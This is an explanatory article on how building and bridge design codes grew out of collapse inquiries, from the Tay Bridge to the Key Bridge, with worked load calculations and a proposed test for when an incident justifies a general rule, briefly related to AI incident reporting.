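# How design codes learned from structural collapses and what AI incident learning lacks

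## What a design code is and what makes a lesson general

A design code is a written set of minimum requirements for structures such as bridges, houses and office towers. Designers must follow it once a law or a contract adopts it. Codes set how much wind, snow and weight a structure must withstand, how engineers must calculate its strength, and what inspectors check before anyone moves in. Many of these requirements go back to particular failures. When a building collapses or nearly collapses, investigators look for the cause, and committees write what they learned into a later edition. *Understanding Building Codes*, an explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has investigated building failures for more than fifty years, outlines this process. One British example is Ronan Point, a London tower block that partly collapsed in 1968 after a minor gas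 explosion. The collapse prompted changes to building codes, according to *Learning from failure*, an article from the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE).

Artificial intelligence (AI) has a much shorter record than structural engineering. Developers, regulators and public databases now collect reports of AI systems that caused harm. It is an open question whether these reports can lead to rules that bind every developer, as collapses led to rules that bind every engineer. Answering it requires knowing what kind of rules a design code contains and what an investigator must find before one failure can justify a requirement for everyone.

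### Loads, resistance and the margin between them

Engineers design a structure by comparing load with resistance. The load is the force or other action on the structure, such as its own weight, the people and furniture inside it, wind, snow, or ground that settles unevenly. Engineers call the permanent weight dead load, and the weight that comes and goes with use live load. The resistance is the strength that a beam, column or other member has to bear the load.

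A limit state is a condition in which a structure is no longer fit for service. The glossary of the American Institute of Steel Construction's *Specification for Structural Steel Buildings* (2016) divides limit states into two kinds. A structure is at a strength limit state when it has reached the maximum load it can carry, and at a serviceability limit state when it still stands but sags, sways or vibrates too much to do its job.

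A safety factor is the margin that engineers keep between load and resistance. Until the 1960s they mostly used a single factor. In NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, Bruce Ellingwood, who led the reform of American load rules from 1978, gives the example of keeping the stress in a member below 60 per cent of the stress at which the material yields, which implies a factor of 5/3. Nobody knew what risk of failure that left. The people who wrote the standard chose the number as a value judgement, based on experience.

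The method that replaced it splits the margin in two. Engineers multiply each load by a load factor, usually larger than 1, because the real load may exceed the estimate. They multiply the calculated strength by a resistance factor, smaller than 1, because the real member may be weaker than the calculation. The factored loads must not exceed the reduced resistance:

φR ≥ γ₁D + γ₂L

Here R is the calculated strength, φ the resistance factor, D the dead load, L the live load, and γ₁ and γ₂ the load factors.

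A steel hanger might carry a dead load of 50 kN and a live load of 30 kN (a kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms). The usual American load factors are 1.2 for dead load and 1.6 for live load, and the resistance factor for yielding in tension is 0.9.

1.2 × 50 + 1.6 × 30 = 60 + 48 = 108 kN

0.9 × R ≥ 108 kN, so R ≥ 120 kN

A hanger passes if its calculated strength is at least 120 kN, no matter who designed it. The engineer then repeats the check for every other relevant limit state, such as fracture at the bolt holes, and for other load combinations, such as wind plus the weight.

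Live load gets the larger factor because its size and position are usually less certain than those of dead load, as Pinkham and Hansell explained in *An Introduction to Load and Resistance Factor Design for Steel Buildings* in 1978. For a total load of 80 kN, the hanger needs 111 kN of strength if 70 kN is dead and 10 kN is live, but 138 kN if 10 kN is dead and 70 kN is live. The old factor of 5/3 would have required 133 kN in both cases, which is too much for the mostly dead load and slightly too little for the mostly live one.

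The factors themselves come from a calculation about probability. Load and resistance both vary around an average, and failure occurs when resistance happens to fall below load. Pinkham and Hansell measure the distance from failure with a safety index, β:

β = ln(Rₘ/Qₘ) / √(V_R² + V_Q²)

Rₘ and Qₘ are the average resistance and the average load effect, and each V is a standard deviation divided by its average. If resistance varies by 15 per cent and load by 20 per cent, the denominator is 0.25, and a β of 3 requires an average resistance about 2.1 times the average load effect. To choose a target β, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis calculated the β implicit in existing rules, which ran from about 2.6 to 3.4 for one set of simple beams. They recommended 3.0 for members and 4.5 for the connections between them. Engineers call this calibration, and it sets the safety level of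 the modern factors to match that of structures that had already proved adequate.

Load factors account only for variation in the loads that somebody has thought to list, so raising a factor from 1.6 to 1.7 would not bring a missing hazard into the calculation. The Arup engineer Lawrence (2023) recalls in *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority* that the gas explosion at Ronan Point exposed failings in the design of a whole type of building, assembled from large prefabricated panels. He adds that existing codes by definition do not fully cover new methods of construction, and that problems with these methods can take years to emerge because engineers design for rare events. Ellingwood writes in his essay for NIST that safety factors set by judgement work well while a technology is stable or changes slowly, because the people who write standards then have time to learn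 from experience.

### Who writes codes, and how they become law

In the United States, professional societies write most of the technical content of design codes. The American Society of Civil Engineers publishes the national standard for loads, and separate bodies for steel, concrete and timber publish standards for calculating the resistance that is checked against those loads. Committees of dozens or sometimes hundreds of volunteers write these standards and issue a new edition every three to six years. The American National Standards Institute, which sets the rules for the process, requires a balance of builders, manufacturers, officials and researchers so that no group dominates. Anyone may propose a change, and the committee has to answer every public comment.

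The International Code Council (ICC), a private non-profit body, then gathers many such standards into model codes, which it revises every three years. Its expert committees vote on proposals at public hearings, but a larger group of government members, mostly building officials, makes the final decision. A model code has no legal force until state or local lawmakers adopt it, and NIST notes that they may tighten it or remove requirements they think too costly.

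Most authorities make only a few changes to the codes they adopt, according to the American Concrete Institute's *Understanding State and Local Code Adoption Processes*. The American Wood Council's *Codes Adoption Map* shows that every state has adopted at least one ICC code in some way, though the number of codes and the manner of adoption vary widely. States also use different editions of the same code. Cocke's *Building Codes*, a February 2018 article for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, reported that Maryland had adopted the 2015 edition of the residential code while neighbouring Virginia still used the 2012 edition.

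Government departments sometimes write codes themselves. Cocke's own department writes the code for factory-built homes, the only building code that the US federal government controls. In Europe, the Eurocodes, a common set of standards for structural design, use limit states and partial safety factors much as the American rules do. The European Commission's *Eurocodes What are they* (2008) says national authorities keep the right to set safety-related values. Public bodies can also write the Eurocodes into construction contracts, so a code can bind a designer by contract as well as by statute.

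A standard is a technical document that a recognised body agrees on, whether or not it is intended to become law. A code is a set of requirements written for adoption. A standard becomes the code of any jurisdiction that adopts it, according to the Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG), an American online reference. A regulation is a requirement that a public authority imposes with the force of law. Guidance is advice that a designer may ignore without breaking any rule. In Britain, for example, the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 oblige employers to monitor and review their safety arrangements, while the regulator's workbook on how to investigate an accident is guidance and leaves the choice of analytical technique to the employer.

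### Kinds of cause

The Health and Safety Executive's workbook *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004) describes a very simple failure, in which a man slips on a patch of oil.

The immediate cause is the most obvious reason for the event, here the oil under his foot. Contributing causes, which the workbook calls underlying causes, are the conditions that let the oil get there and stay there, such as poor maintenance, poor housekeeping and a lack of supervision. A root cause is a technical or organisational condition whose removal would prevent a whole class of failures, not only the one that occurred. Here the root cause is that management has no commitment to safety and no adequate system for managing it. Fixing this would prevent not just one fall, as wiping the floor does, but also other accidents such as a burn from an unserviced boiler or a hand caught in an unguarded saw.

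Probable cause is an investigator's formal finding on what most likely produced the failure, rather than a layer of the explanation like the other terms. For the man and the oil, the finding might be that he slipped on oil from a machine that his employer had no arrangements to maintain. An investigator could also stop at "he slipped on oil", which would be true, but the only lesson would be to clean up the oil.

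How far back to trace a cause is a matter of judgement, and common models of causation suggest different answers. The Health and Safety Executive draws a row of dominoes with the root cause at the head, and holds that root causes are almost inevitably failures of management, organisation or planning. ICE prefers the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which each line of defence is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. On that view, an accident may have no single root cause, but several weaknesses that were each worth fixing. Some structural collapses also have technical root causes. If a code omits a hazard, a well-run firm can follow every rule in it and still put up an unsafe building. The definition used here therefore includes both management and technical causes.

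A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Luck often decides whether harm occurs, so the causes of a near miss are as worth finding as those of an accident. They are also easier to find, because witnesses speak more freely when nobody has been hurt and nobody expects a lawsuit, as the Health and Safety Executive observes. Structural engineers lose much of this information. Lawrence writes that firms usually keep design mistakes confidential for legal or reputational reasons, and that an engineer can repeat the same error for years while completing an impressive list of buildings, all flawed.

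An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that some definitions also include events that nearly led to harm. An AI near miss is an event in which an AI system could have caused harm but did not.

### A five-part test for a general rule

A general rule is a requirement drawn from one failure that applies to every design exposed to the same hazard, and that somebody can check before use. The test below breaks that definition into parts. It is this reference's own yardstick, not one that engineers or regulators have agreed on. A general rule:

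1. names a hazard independently of the product that failed;
2. gives a check with a pass mark that somebody can make before use;
3. binds every designer;
4. has an enforcer who is able to refuse approval;
5. says what happens to existing stock, meaning the structures or systems already in use when the rule arrives.

Naming the hazard separately from the product lets a lesson apply to other designs. An instruction to repair a particular leaking machine protects only the people who walk past it, while a requirement about slippery floors also protects people in workplaces that have never had the machine.

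The pass mark can be calculated, like the 120 kN that the hanger needs, or it can be set by a prescriptive rule, which is simpler and spares the builder any calculation. Cocke describes such a rule for the ground floor of a two-storey house, where wall studs of the smaller common size may stand at most 16 inches apart, and those of the larger size 24 inches. With either type, two inspectors with the same drawings should reach the same answer. By contrast, the Health and Safety Executive cites as a bad example the recommendation that "operators must take care not to touch the cutters during run-down". No one can verify that before the machine starts. Organisational root causes are hard to turn into checkable rules because commitment to safety can't be measured. A rule can address them only indirectly, by requiring something that an inspector can see, such as a maintenance record or a second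 engineer's signature.

"Every designer" has to mean every designer within a jurisdiction. American building codes differ between states, so they would not qualify under a stricter reading, and neither would the Eurocodes. The requirement excludes a rule that binds only the firm that had the accident, or only firms that volunteer.

Officials can withhold consent at several points in a construction project. Builders usually submit plans before they receive a permit, inspectors visit at critical stages, and the local authority approves occupation at the end. Problems cost least to correct while the design is still on paper. Lawrence thinks formal checks are very unlikely to catch every mistake in a building, and puts more trust in a competent team that questions its own work. The power to refuse consent still matters, because without it a designer who disagrees with a rule could go ahead anyway.

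Building codes are most lenient toward existing buildings. Cocke explains that owners generally need not upgrade a finished building when the code changes, but renovations typically must meet the current rules, so one house may contain parts built to several editions. Where the danger is serious enough, engineers write separate requirements for old structures. AISC, for instance, has issued a standard for evaluating and retrofitting existing steel buildings against earthquakes. A rule can pass this part of the test by exempting existing structures, as long as the exemption is explicit. If the rule doesn't address them, nobody knows whether the thousands of structures with the same flaw are lawful, dangerous or both.

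## Collapse inquiries that found a hazard missing from the rules

Some structures collapse even though their designers broke no written rule, because no rule covered the hazard that destroyed them. The rules omitted wind for British railway bridges in 1879, explosions inside flats for London tower blocks in 1968, and ships straying from their channel for American road bridges in 1980. Inquiries into these collapses led to numerical requirements. The wind rule took less than two years, and the ship rule took eleven.

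### The Tay Bridge and wind pressure

On 28 December 1879 a storm blew down the thirteen high girders of the railway bridge across the Tay estuary at Dundee, Scotland, killing everyone on the train that was crossing them. The girders rested on tall piers of iron columns, and diagonal ties between the columns, known as cross bracing, kept the piers upright against the wind. Within days the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railway safety, set up a court of inquiry. The Courier's *The Tay Rail Bridge disaster report published 140 years ago* lists its members as Henry Rothery, the Commissioner of Wrecks; Colonel William Yolland, the Chief Inspector of Railways; and William Barlow, president of the Institution of Civil Engineers.

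The bridge's designer, Sir Thomas Bouch, allowed for a wind pressure of 10 pounds per square foot, according to *Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages*. This was the lowest figure anyone had recommended to him, according to *Wind Theory*, another page on the site, and French and American engineers were then using 40 to 50. Other accounts hold that he made no explicit allowance for wind. He broke no rule in either case, because Britain had no rule on wind loading. He had written to Yolland in October 1869 to ask whether he needed to consider wind on shorter spans, according to Martin's *Court of Inquiry Findings*, and the Board of Trade required no special allowance. The Board inspector who passed the finished bridge in 1878 could have kept it closed, but he had no required wind pressure to check it against.

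The court concluded that the cross bracing and its fastenings were too weak for the gale. Martin reports that it also thought the bridge could have survived that night if the piers had been properly built and maintained, though with less than the usual safety factor of 4 or 5. Benjamin Baker, who later co-designed the Forth Bridge, examined every exposed structure near the wreck. He concluded that the wind pressure had not exceeded 15 pounds per square foot, according to the Open University's teaching material on the disaster.

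Baker's estimate makes it hard to blame the low wind allowance alone. Bracing designed for 10 pounds with a safety factor of 4 should hold until about 40, but by his estimate the bridge fell at less than half that. The Open University's *Myths persist* also rejects the idea that wind alone brought the bridge down, citing how far the structure had deteriorated before the storm.

The three members of the court agreed on the cause but wrote two reports. *The Tay Bridge Reports*, published in The Spectator in July 1880, explained that the members differed over whether to mention certain facts. Yolland and Barlow thought it was not the court's job to apportion blame. They also disagreed with Rothery about who should write the missing rule. According to *On this day*, a 2021 thread on a rail passengers' forum, the two engineers wanted the Board of Trade to set a figure, and Rothery wanted the engineering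 profession to decide on one first.

The Board of Trade appointed a committee, which included both Yolland and Barlow. In June 1881 the Board's president, Joseph Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that its report would arrive shortly after the Whitsun recess, as Hansard, the parliamentary record, shows. The committee recommended that designers of railway bridges allow for 56 pounds per square foot, or 2.7 kN per square metre. They had to apply a safety factor of 4, or 2 where only the structure's own weight stopped it from overturning. To convert wind speed into pressure, the committee used a simple formula:

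P = V²/100

P is the greatest pressure in pounds per square foot, and V is the number of miles the wind travels in an hour. A wind averaging 75 miles an hour gives a pressure of 56. With the safety factor, the bracing had to be able to resist 224 pounds per square foot, more than five times the 40 that Bouch's allowance implied.

This rule does well on most of the five-part test. It addresses wind as a hazard for any bridge design, and anyone with the drawings can check a design against the required figure. It covered every railway company, and the Board's inspectors could refuse to let a new line open. For the Forth Bridge, Parliament went further and required the Board to inspect the work directly at every stage. The rule did less for existing viaducts, because it applied to new designs and did not require anyone to recalculate old ones. It also left out road bridges, which are exposed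 to the same gales. A fixed pressure also does not account for wind making a flexible deck swing, which destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the United States in 1940.

### Ronan Point and disproportionate collapse

Early on 16 May 1968, a tenant on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in east London, struck a match to light her cooker. Gas had leaked into the flat overnight, and the match set off an explosion that brought down one corner of the building. She survived, but four other people died.

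Ronan Point was about two months old. Its builders had assembled it from storey-high, factory-made concrete panels, with no separate frame of columns and beams. The wall panels carried the floors, and each wall stood on the one below. Little more than friction, mortar and the weight of the storeys above held the panels in place. Near the top, less weight pressed down on the joints, so a sideways push could dislodge a wall more easily.

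The explosion pushed out the load-bearing wall panels at the corner of the flat. The walls and floors above that corner lost their support and fell. Their debris overloaded the floor below, and one floor after another gave way almost to the ground. Engineers call a collapse disproportionate when it extends far beyond the local damage that started it.

The government appointed an inquiry under the barrister Hugh Griffiths, with two professors of engineering, Sir Alfred Pugsley and Sir Owen Saunders. They traced the leak to a substandard brass nut on the pipe that fed the cooker. They also asked why a domestic gas explosion that was not exceptionally violent had destroyed a whole corner of a tower. The designers had assumed that every wall would stay in place, and the regulations they followed did not require them to consider what would happen if one were lost. The inquiry warned that high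 winds or a fire could set off the same kind of collapse.

The government amended the Building Regulations in 1970. For buildings of five or more storeys, the amendment gave designers two ways to comply.

One is notional removal, in which the engineer takes load-bearing members, such as columns or lengths of wall, out of the calculation one at a time and works out how much of the building would fall in each case. The damage must not spread beyond the storey concerned and those directly above and below it. On each of these storeys, it must not exceed 15 per cent of the floor area or 70 square metres, whichever is less. In a block with floors of 400 square metres, losing one wall may therefore bring down no more than 60 square metres on any storey.

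The other applies to a member whose loss would cause more damage than that. Engineers now call this a key element and must make it strong enough to stay in place under a pressure of 34 kN per square metre, or about 5 pounds per square inch. A wall panel 2.5 metres high and 4 metres long has an area of 10 square metres, so it must resist a sideways force of 340 kN, roughly the weight of 34 tonnes. This pressure is nearly thirteen times the 56 pounds per square foot that the Tay committee chose for wind.

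Codes of practice then added a simpler method, which is to tie the building together. Horizontal ties are continuous steel bars or beams that run through each floor and connect the walls or columns on either side. Vertical ties run up through the walls and columns from the foundations to the roof. If a support fails, the floor above can sag and hang from the ties while its load passes to the neighbouring supports. For a building with a frame, the Eurocode on accidental loads gives the force that each internal horizontal tie must resist:

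T = 0.8 (g + ψq) s L, and at least 75 kN

Here g and q are the permanent and live loads per square metre of floor, ψ is the share of the live load likely to be present during an accident, s is the spacing between ties, and L is the span. The engineer can calculate the force without knowing what might remove the column. With a permanent load of 4 kN per square metre, a live load of 3 kN per square metre, ψ = 0.5, ties 3 metres apart and a span of 6 metres, the force is 0.8 × (4 + 0.5 × 3) × 3 × 6, or about 79 kN.

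The five-storey threshold excluded shorter buildings, though gas can explode in a four-storey block too. In 2004, new official guidance for England and Wales replaced the threshold with consequence classes, which group buildings by how many people a collapse would endanger. The Eurocodes use much the same system.

| Class | Typical buildings | What the designer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Houses of up to four storeys | Nothing beyond ordinary good design |
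| 2A | Flats, offices and hotels of up to four storeys | Provide horizontal ties, or anchor the floors to the walls |
| 2B | Flats, offices and hotels of five to fifteen storeys | Provide horizontal and vertical ties, or check notional removal and strengthen any key elements |
| 3 | Taller buildings and large stadiums | Assess all the hazards that the building may reasonably face |

A new Ronan Point would be in class 3, where ties alone are not enough.

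The rule passes the first part of the test more fully than the wind rule does. Notional removal covers a bomb or a lorry hitting a column as well as a gas leak, and applies to steel and brick as well as concrete panels. The rule has a pass mark and binds every designer of a building above the threshold, and local authorities could reject plans that failed it.

The regulations did not apply to existing towers, but in November 1968 the government asked local councils to have their tall panel-built blocks assessed, and to strengthen them or remove the gas where necessary. Blocks without gas had to withstand half the pressure, 17 kN per square metre. The request was not legally binding, and a calculation could not show how well the builders had made the joints. When the council took down Ronan Point in 1986, having rebuilt and strengthened it after the collapse, engineers found joints missing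 much of their mortar.

### Sunshine Skyway and the ship collision formula

On 9 May 1980 the cargo ship *Summit Venture* hit a pier of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Tampa Bay, Florida, during a squall. A long section of the roadway fell into the water, and 35 people died. American bridge designers followed specifications from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), and the 1969 edition did not mention ship collisions.

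The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. It asked the Federal Highway Administration for standards to protect bridge piers. The NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) gives the history. The highway administration already had a study of protective devices, and it commissioned laboratory tests on models. In 1988 eleven states helped it pay for a project to draft a design code. AASHTO adopted the result as a guide in 1991 and added the guide's method to its main bridge specifications in 1994. The federal government now requires that method for new bridges on the National Highway System.

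The method estimates the annual frequency of collapse (AF), which is the probability that a ship will bring the bridge down in any one year:

AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

N is the number of ships that pass each year. PA is the probability that a ship goes off course, and PG is the probability that a ship off course hits the bridge. PC is the probability that the bridge collapses when a ship hits it. PF adjusts for anything that shields the piers, such as an artificial island, and equals 1 if nothing shields them.

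Suppose that 5,000 ships a year pass an unprotected bridge. One passage in 10,000 goes wrong, which sends a ship off course every two years on average. One in ten of those ships hits the bridge, so there is a collision every twenty years. If 2 per cent of collisions cause a collapse, the bridge falls once in a thousand years:

5,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.001

AASHTO accepts 0.001 for a typical bridge. For a "critical/essential" bridge, one that is an important link in the road network the military relies on, the limit is 0.0001, and this bridge's result would be ten times that. The designer could build islands that stop nine out of ten stray ships, which reduces PF to 0.1 and brings the result down to the limit. Stronger piers or a longer span would also help. A real calculation repeats the multiplication for every exposed pier and every class of ship, then adds the results.

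### The Key Bridge and the exemption for older bridges

The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore opened in 1977, fourteen years before the guide. Its designers planned for ship collisions even though the specifications did not cover them. They included four dolphins, which are round structures in the water, 28 feet across, that can stop or deflect a ship. They also surrounded the two main piers with fenders of timber and crushable concrete.

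The fenders protected the bridge once, when the *Blue Nagoya*, a 390-foot container ship, lost its steering about 600 yards away and ran into Pier 17. The fender stopped the ship, and the pier's columns suffered only minor damage. The collision wrecked the fender, and workers rebuilt it to the original specification. The NTSB dates the collision to 1980 in its March 2025 report and to 1977 in its final report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025).

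On 26 March 2024 the *Dali*, a 984-foot container ship about ten times as heavy as the *Blue Nagoya*, lost power, passed the dolphins without touching them and hit the same pier. The central part of the bridge collapsed, killing six members of a road crew. The NTSB found that the probable cause was a power loss from a loose signal wire, which a badly placed label had kept from seating properly in its terminal. It also found that the lack of measures to protect the bridge contributed to the collapse and the deaths.

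A rule about wire labels would help only ships with similar wiring. The AASHTO formula uses a single probability that a ship will go off course, whatever the reason, so it covered the *Dali* without anyone having to foresee the loose wire. After the collapse, the NTSB applied the formula to the Key Bridge and calculated a collapse frequency of 0.002921 a year, or about one collapse every 340 years. This was almost 30 times the limit for a bridge classed as critical/essential, as the Key Bridge was. Piers 17 and 18, on either side of the channel, accounted for 98 per cent of the risk.

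The bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had never done this calculation. AASHTO had recommended it for older bridges since 1991, but neither AASHTO nor the Federal Highway Administration could require it. The highway administration can legally require assessments of existing bridges only for the live load they can carry. Inspectors rated the Key Bridge satisfactory in 2021 and 2023, but they were checking for deterioration, and a pier in perfect condition can still be too weak to withstand ships larger than those in use when it was built.

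Maryland's officials almost certainly knew about the guide. The NTSB notes that the state's highway agency sat on the committee that developed the 2009 edition. The Transportation Authority belonged to an AASHTO subcommittee on the bridge specifications that refer to the guide. CBS News reported that the authority still maintains the *Dali* was solely at fault. Even if the ship was entirely to blame for the collision, the authority, which owned the bridge, could have known beforehand that the bridge was unlikely to survive one.

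The NTSB then looked for other bridges that dated from before 1996, stood at least 80 feet above the water, and had piers in a waterway and enough traffic from ocean-going ships. It found 72, and the owners of only four had made a recent assessment and were acting on it or about to. The other 68, which belong to 30 owners, include the Golden Gate Bridge, the Brooklyn Bridge and the replacement for the Sunshine Skyway. Nobody knew how great the risk to these bridges was, and the agency said in its press release that it was not predicting that any of them would fall.

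By late November 2025, owners had reported that 14 bridges were over the limit and 22 were under it, and they were still working on 32, according to the NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses*. Both spans of Maryland's Bay Bridge, which has the same owner as the Key Bridge, were over the limit, and the new Sunshine Skyway was under it. The NTSB did not check the owners' calculations. A study for the Mackinac Bridge Authority in Michigan has since put its bridge, one of the 32, below the limit.

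A calculation also goes out of date as ships change. The Coast Guard visited 11 port areas for an inquiry after the Baltimore collapse, and the worst case it heard most often was a ship hitting a bridge. Coast Guard rules require a review of critical waterways at least every five years. Yet 18 of the 41 zones it surveyed had no record of completing one since 2015, according to Schuler (2026), in *Coast Guard Key Bridge Inquiry Finds U.S. Ports Facing Growing Risks*. The programme responsible for the reviews lacked nearly a third of its staff.

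For new bridges on the national network, the collision rule passes the first four parts of the test. Strictly, it also passes the fifth, because the exemption for older bridges was explicit. But the exemption covered both the duty to strengthen an old bridge and the duty to find out whether it needed strengthening. Rebuilding the piers of every old bridge would have been very expensive, which is a fair reason not to require it. Calculating whether a bridge needs strengthening costs far less. The NTSB puts the cost of replacing the Key Bridge at $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion.

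### What one inquiry can and cannot show

One collapse can prove that a hazard exists, but it cannot show how common the hazard is. At the level of risk the NTSB calculated for the Key Bridge, a bridge has about a 13 per cent chance of collapsing within 47 years, the age the Key Bridge reached. At AASHTO's limit for critical bridges, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. A single collapse is possible at either level, and the NTSB could tell which applied because it had records of ship movements, the shape of the channel and the strength of the piers. Likewise, one AI incident can prove that a system is capable of a certain failure, but it cannot show how often the failure happens or how many other systems would fail in the same way.

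An inquiry also cannot settle how strong the next structure should be. The Tay court could say that the bracing was too weak, but the committee needed wind records from other places and storms to set its figure of 56 pounds per square foot. Baker later put pressure gauges at the Forth Bridge site and found that a large board registered less pressure per square foot than a small one, because a gust rarely strikes a wide area with full force at once. The committee's figure was therefore probably cautious for a long span. AASHTO's limits depend on a judgement about how much risk the public should accept, which investigators cannot derive from wreckage.

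The 34 kN per square metre load for key elements comes from estimates of the pressure in one London flat. Other explosions can be weaker or stronger, depending on how much gas has collected and how soon the windows break and release the pressure. Engineers treat the number as a convention, not as the maximum pressure a gas explosion can produce. Notional removal doesn't require choosing a pressure, because the engineer assumes the wall is already gone and only has to show that the rest of the building will stand without it.

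## Collapse inquiries that found failures of checking and inspection

Other structures have collapsed even though the rules already covered the hazard. The Hyatt Regency hotel walkways that fell in Kansas City in 1981 did not meet the city's building code. The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, which fell in 2007, had steel plates too thin for the specifications of its day. A stricter limit would not have prevented either collapse, because nobody had checked these parts against the existing limit. Inquiries into such collapses led to rules about who must check a structure, which parts they must check, and when.

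### The Quebec Bridge

On 29 August 1907 the unfinished Quebec Bridge collapsed into the St Lawrence River. Seventy-five workers died and 11 survived, according to the abstract of *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*. The Canadian government appointed three engineers as a royal commission. They found that the lower chords, the main steel members along the bottom of the bridge, had failed near one of the piers because of defective design.

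They also found that the designers had underestimated the bridge's own weight. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, had lengthened the span, and nobody had recalculated the stresses, according to the construction magazine ENR. The weight rose by 18 per cent. By the time anyone noticed, the contractor had made much of the steel, and Cooper decided the extra stress was acceptable. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) concluded that this error alone would have condemned the bridge, even if the lower chords had been strong enough.

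Nobody on the project could overrule Cooper. The minister of railways had wanted to hire an engineer to check Cooper's work and have the final word, but Cooper and both companies objected, and the minister gave way. The company that owned the bridge did not have an experienced bridge engineer as its chief engineer, which the commission called a mistake that led to "loose and inefficient supervision".

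In the summer of 1907 some of the Quebec Bridge's compressed members began to bow. Cooper and the contractor thought the bends were old or came from knocks during construction. Norman McLure, Cooper's inspector on site, disagreed because he found no sign of impact. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge Collapse* reports that the bow in one member grew from 19 to 57 millimetres in two weeks. Cooper ordered work to stop on 29 August, and the bridge fell that evening. The commission believed that nobody could have saved the bridge after 27 August, but that better judgement by those in charge might have saved the workers.

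The commission blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and the contractor's designer, but did not accuse either man of negligence or penny-pinching. It added that Cooper's record had justified everyone's confidence in him. This strongly supports independent checking, because choosing a more reputable engineer would not have solved the problem.

The commission's fifteen findings show that the project lacked a second engineer with the authority to say no, but none of them proposes a new institution. There is only weak evidence for the claim, made in some accounts, that the collapse led to the founding of two American bodies, AASHTO in 1914 and AISC in 1921. AASHTO began as an association of American state highway departments, while the bridge belonged to a Canadian railway company. The collapse may have influenced some of the founders, but the order of the dates does not show that it did.

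### The Silver Bridge and national inspection standards

The Silver Bridge carried a road over the Ohio River at Point Pleasant, West Virginia. It hung from two chains instead of wire cables. Each link was a pair of long steel bars, called eyebars, with a hole, or "eye", at each end. Steel pins through the eyes joined the links. On 15 December 1967 one eye broke. The other bar in the pair slipped off its pin, and the bridge fell within about a minute, killing 46 people.

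Corrosion and repeated loading had caused a small crack to grow inside the eye over the bridge's 40-year life. The engineers who designed the bridge in 1927 did not know that this kind of steel could crack in that way in a rural setting. The crack was also hidden, and no inspection method of the time could have found it without taking the joint apart, according to NTSB's *Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge*.

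Inspectors judged the bridge safe in 1955, 1961 and 1965, but they looked only at the surfaces they could see. Griggs (2022), in *Silver Bridge Failure 1967 (aka Point Pleasant Bridge)*, notes that a panel of engineers had recommended chains for another bridge in 1903 partly because inspectors could reach every part of them. The Silver Bridge also had only two bars in each link, while earlier chain bridges often had many more. With three or more, the remaining bars might have held when one broke.

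The United States had no national requirement for how often owners must inspect bridges or who was qualified to do it. Congress called for one in the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1968, and the Federal Highway Administration adopted the National Bridge Inspection Standards on 27 April 1971. Owners must inspect every public bridge longer than 20 feet every two years, and more often if the risk is higher. Congress acted on the discovery that nobody was responsible for inspecting bridges, before investigators could explain the collapse. In October 1968 the NTSB had still not determined why the eyebar broke, and it did not publish its final report until December 1970, although Griggs presents the law as a result of the board's conclusions.

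The new standards would probably not have saved the Silver Bridge, since a visual inspection every two years would have missed the crack, as earlier inspections did. They address a much larger group of dangers that regular inspections can find, such as rust, visible cracks and crumbling concrete. Even with inspection, engineers could not assure the public that a similarly designed bridge at St Marys was free of the same flaw, so the authorities closed and demolished it.

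### Mianus River, Schoharie Creek and the parts inspectors missed

On 28 June 1983 a 100-foot section of the Interstate 95 bridge over the Mianus River in Connecticut fell 70 feet into the water, killing three people. The section hung from steel hangers held on pins, and rust had pushed the hangers sideways. Inspectors had checked the bridge routinely, as the national standards required, but had not detected the movement.

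The NTSB's recommendations led the Federal Highway Administration to create an inspection programme for fracture-critical members. These are steel parts, such as the Silver Bridge's eyebars, whose failure would bring down some or all of a bridge because no other part can take over the load. Inspectors must now give these parts special attention.

Underwater inspection was another gap. A river in flood can wash away the soil around a bridge's foundations. This process, called scour, is the most common cause of highway bridge failures in the United States, but before 1985 the Federal Highway Administration had not emphasised underwater inspection or required its offices to review whether states could do it. Scour brought down a bridge near Mobile, Alabama, in April 1985, and the agency began to pay more attention to the problem that June. The New York Thruway bridge over Schoharie Creek collapsed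 in April 1987, killing ten people, and a bridge over the Hatchie River in Tennessee collapsed two years later, killing eight.

Schoharie Creek is the best known of the three collapses, but it did not change the rules alone. In an appendix to *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008), the NTSB credits its recommendations after both Schoharie Creek and the Hatchie River with producing a comprehensive underwater inspection programme. The general duty to inspect dated from 1971, but hangers and the riverbed were not clearly included until more people had died.

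### The Hyatt Regency walkways

Two of the walkways across the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hung one above the other, at the second and fourth floors. On 17 July 1981, about a year after the hotel opened, both fell onto the crowd below, killing 114 people.

Beams running across each walkway rested on nuts screwed onto vertical steel rods. In the original design, each rod ran unbroken from the roof through a fourth-floor beam to a second-floor beam. If each walkway puts a load P on the rod, each nut carries P and the top of the rod carries 2P. The fourth-floor beam does not carry the weight of the walkway below.

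The company making the steelwork, Havens Steel, proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones. One ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the other hung from that beam and held up the second-floor walkway. The nut under the fourth-floor beam now had to carry both walkways:

One rod: load on the fourth-floor connection = P

Two rods: load on the fourth-floor connection = P + P = 2P

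Two people hanging from a rope show the difference. If both grip the rope, each person's hands hold one person's weight. If the lower person instead holds the upper one's legs, the rope carries the same load, but the upper person's hands must hold twice as much.

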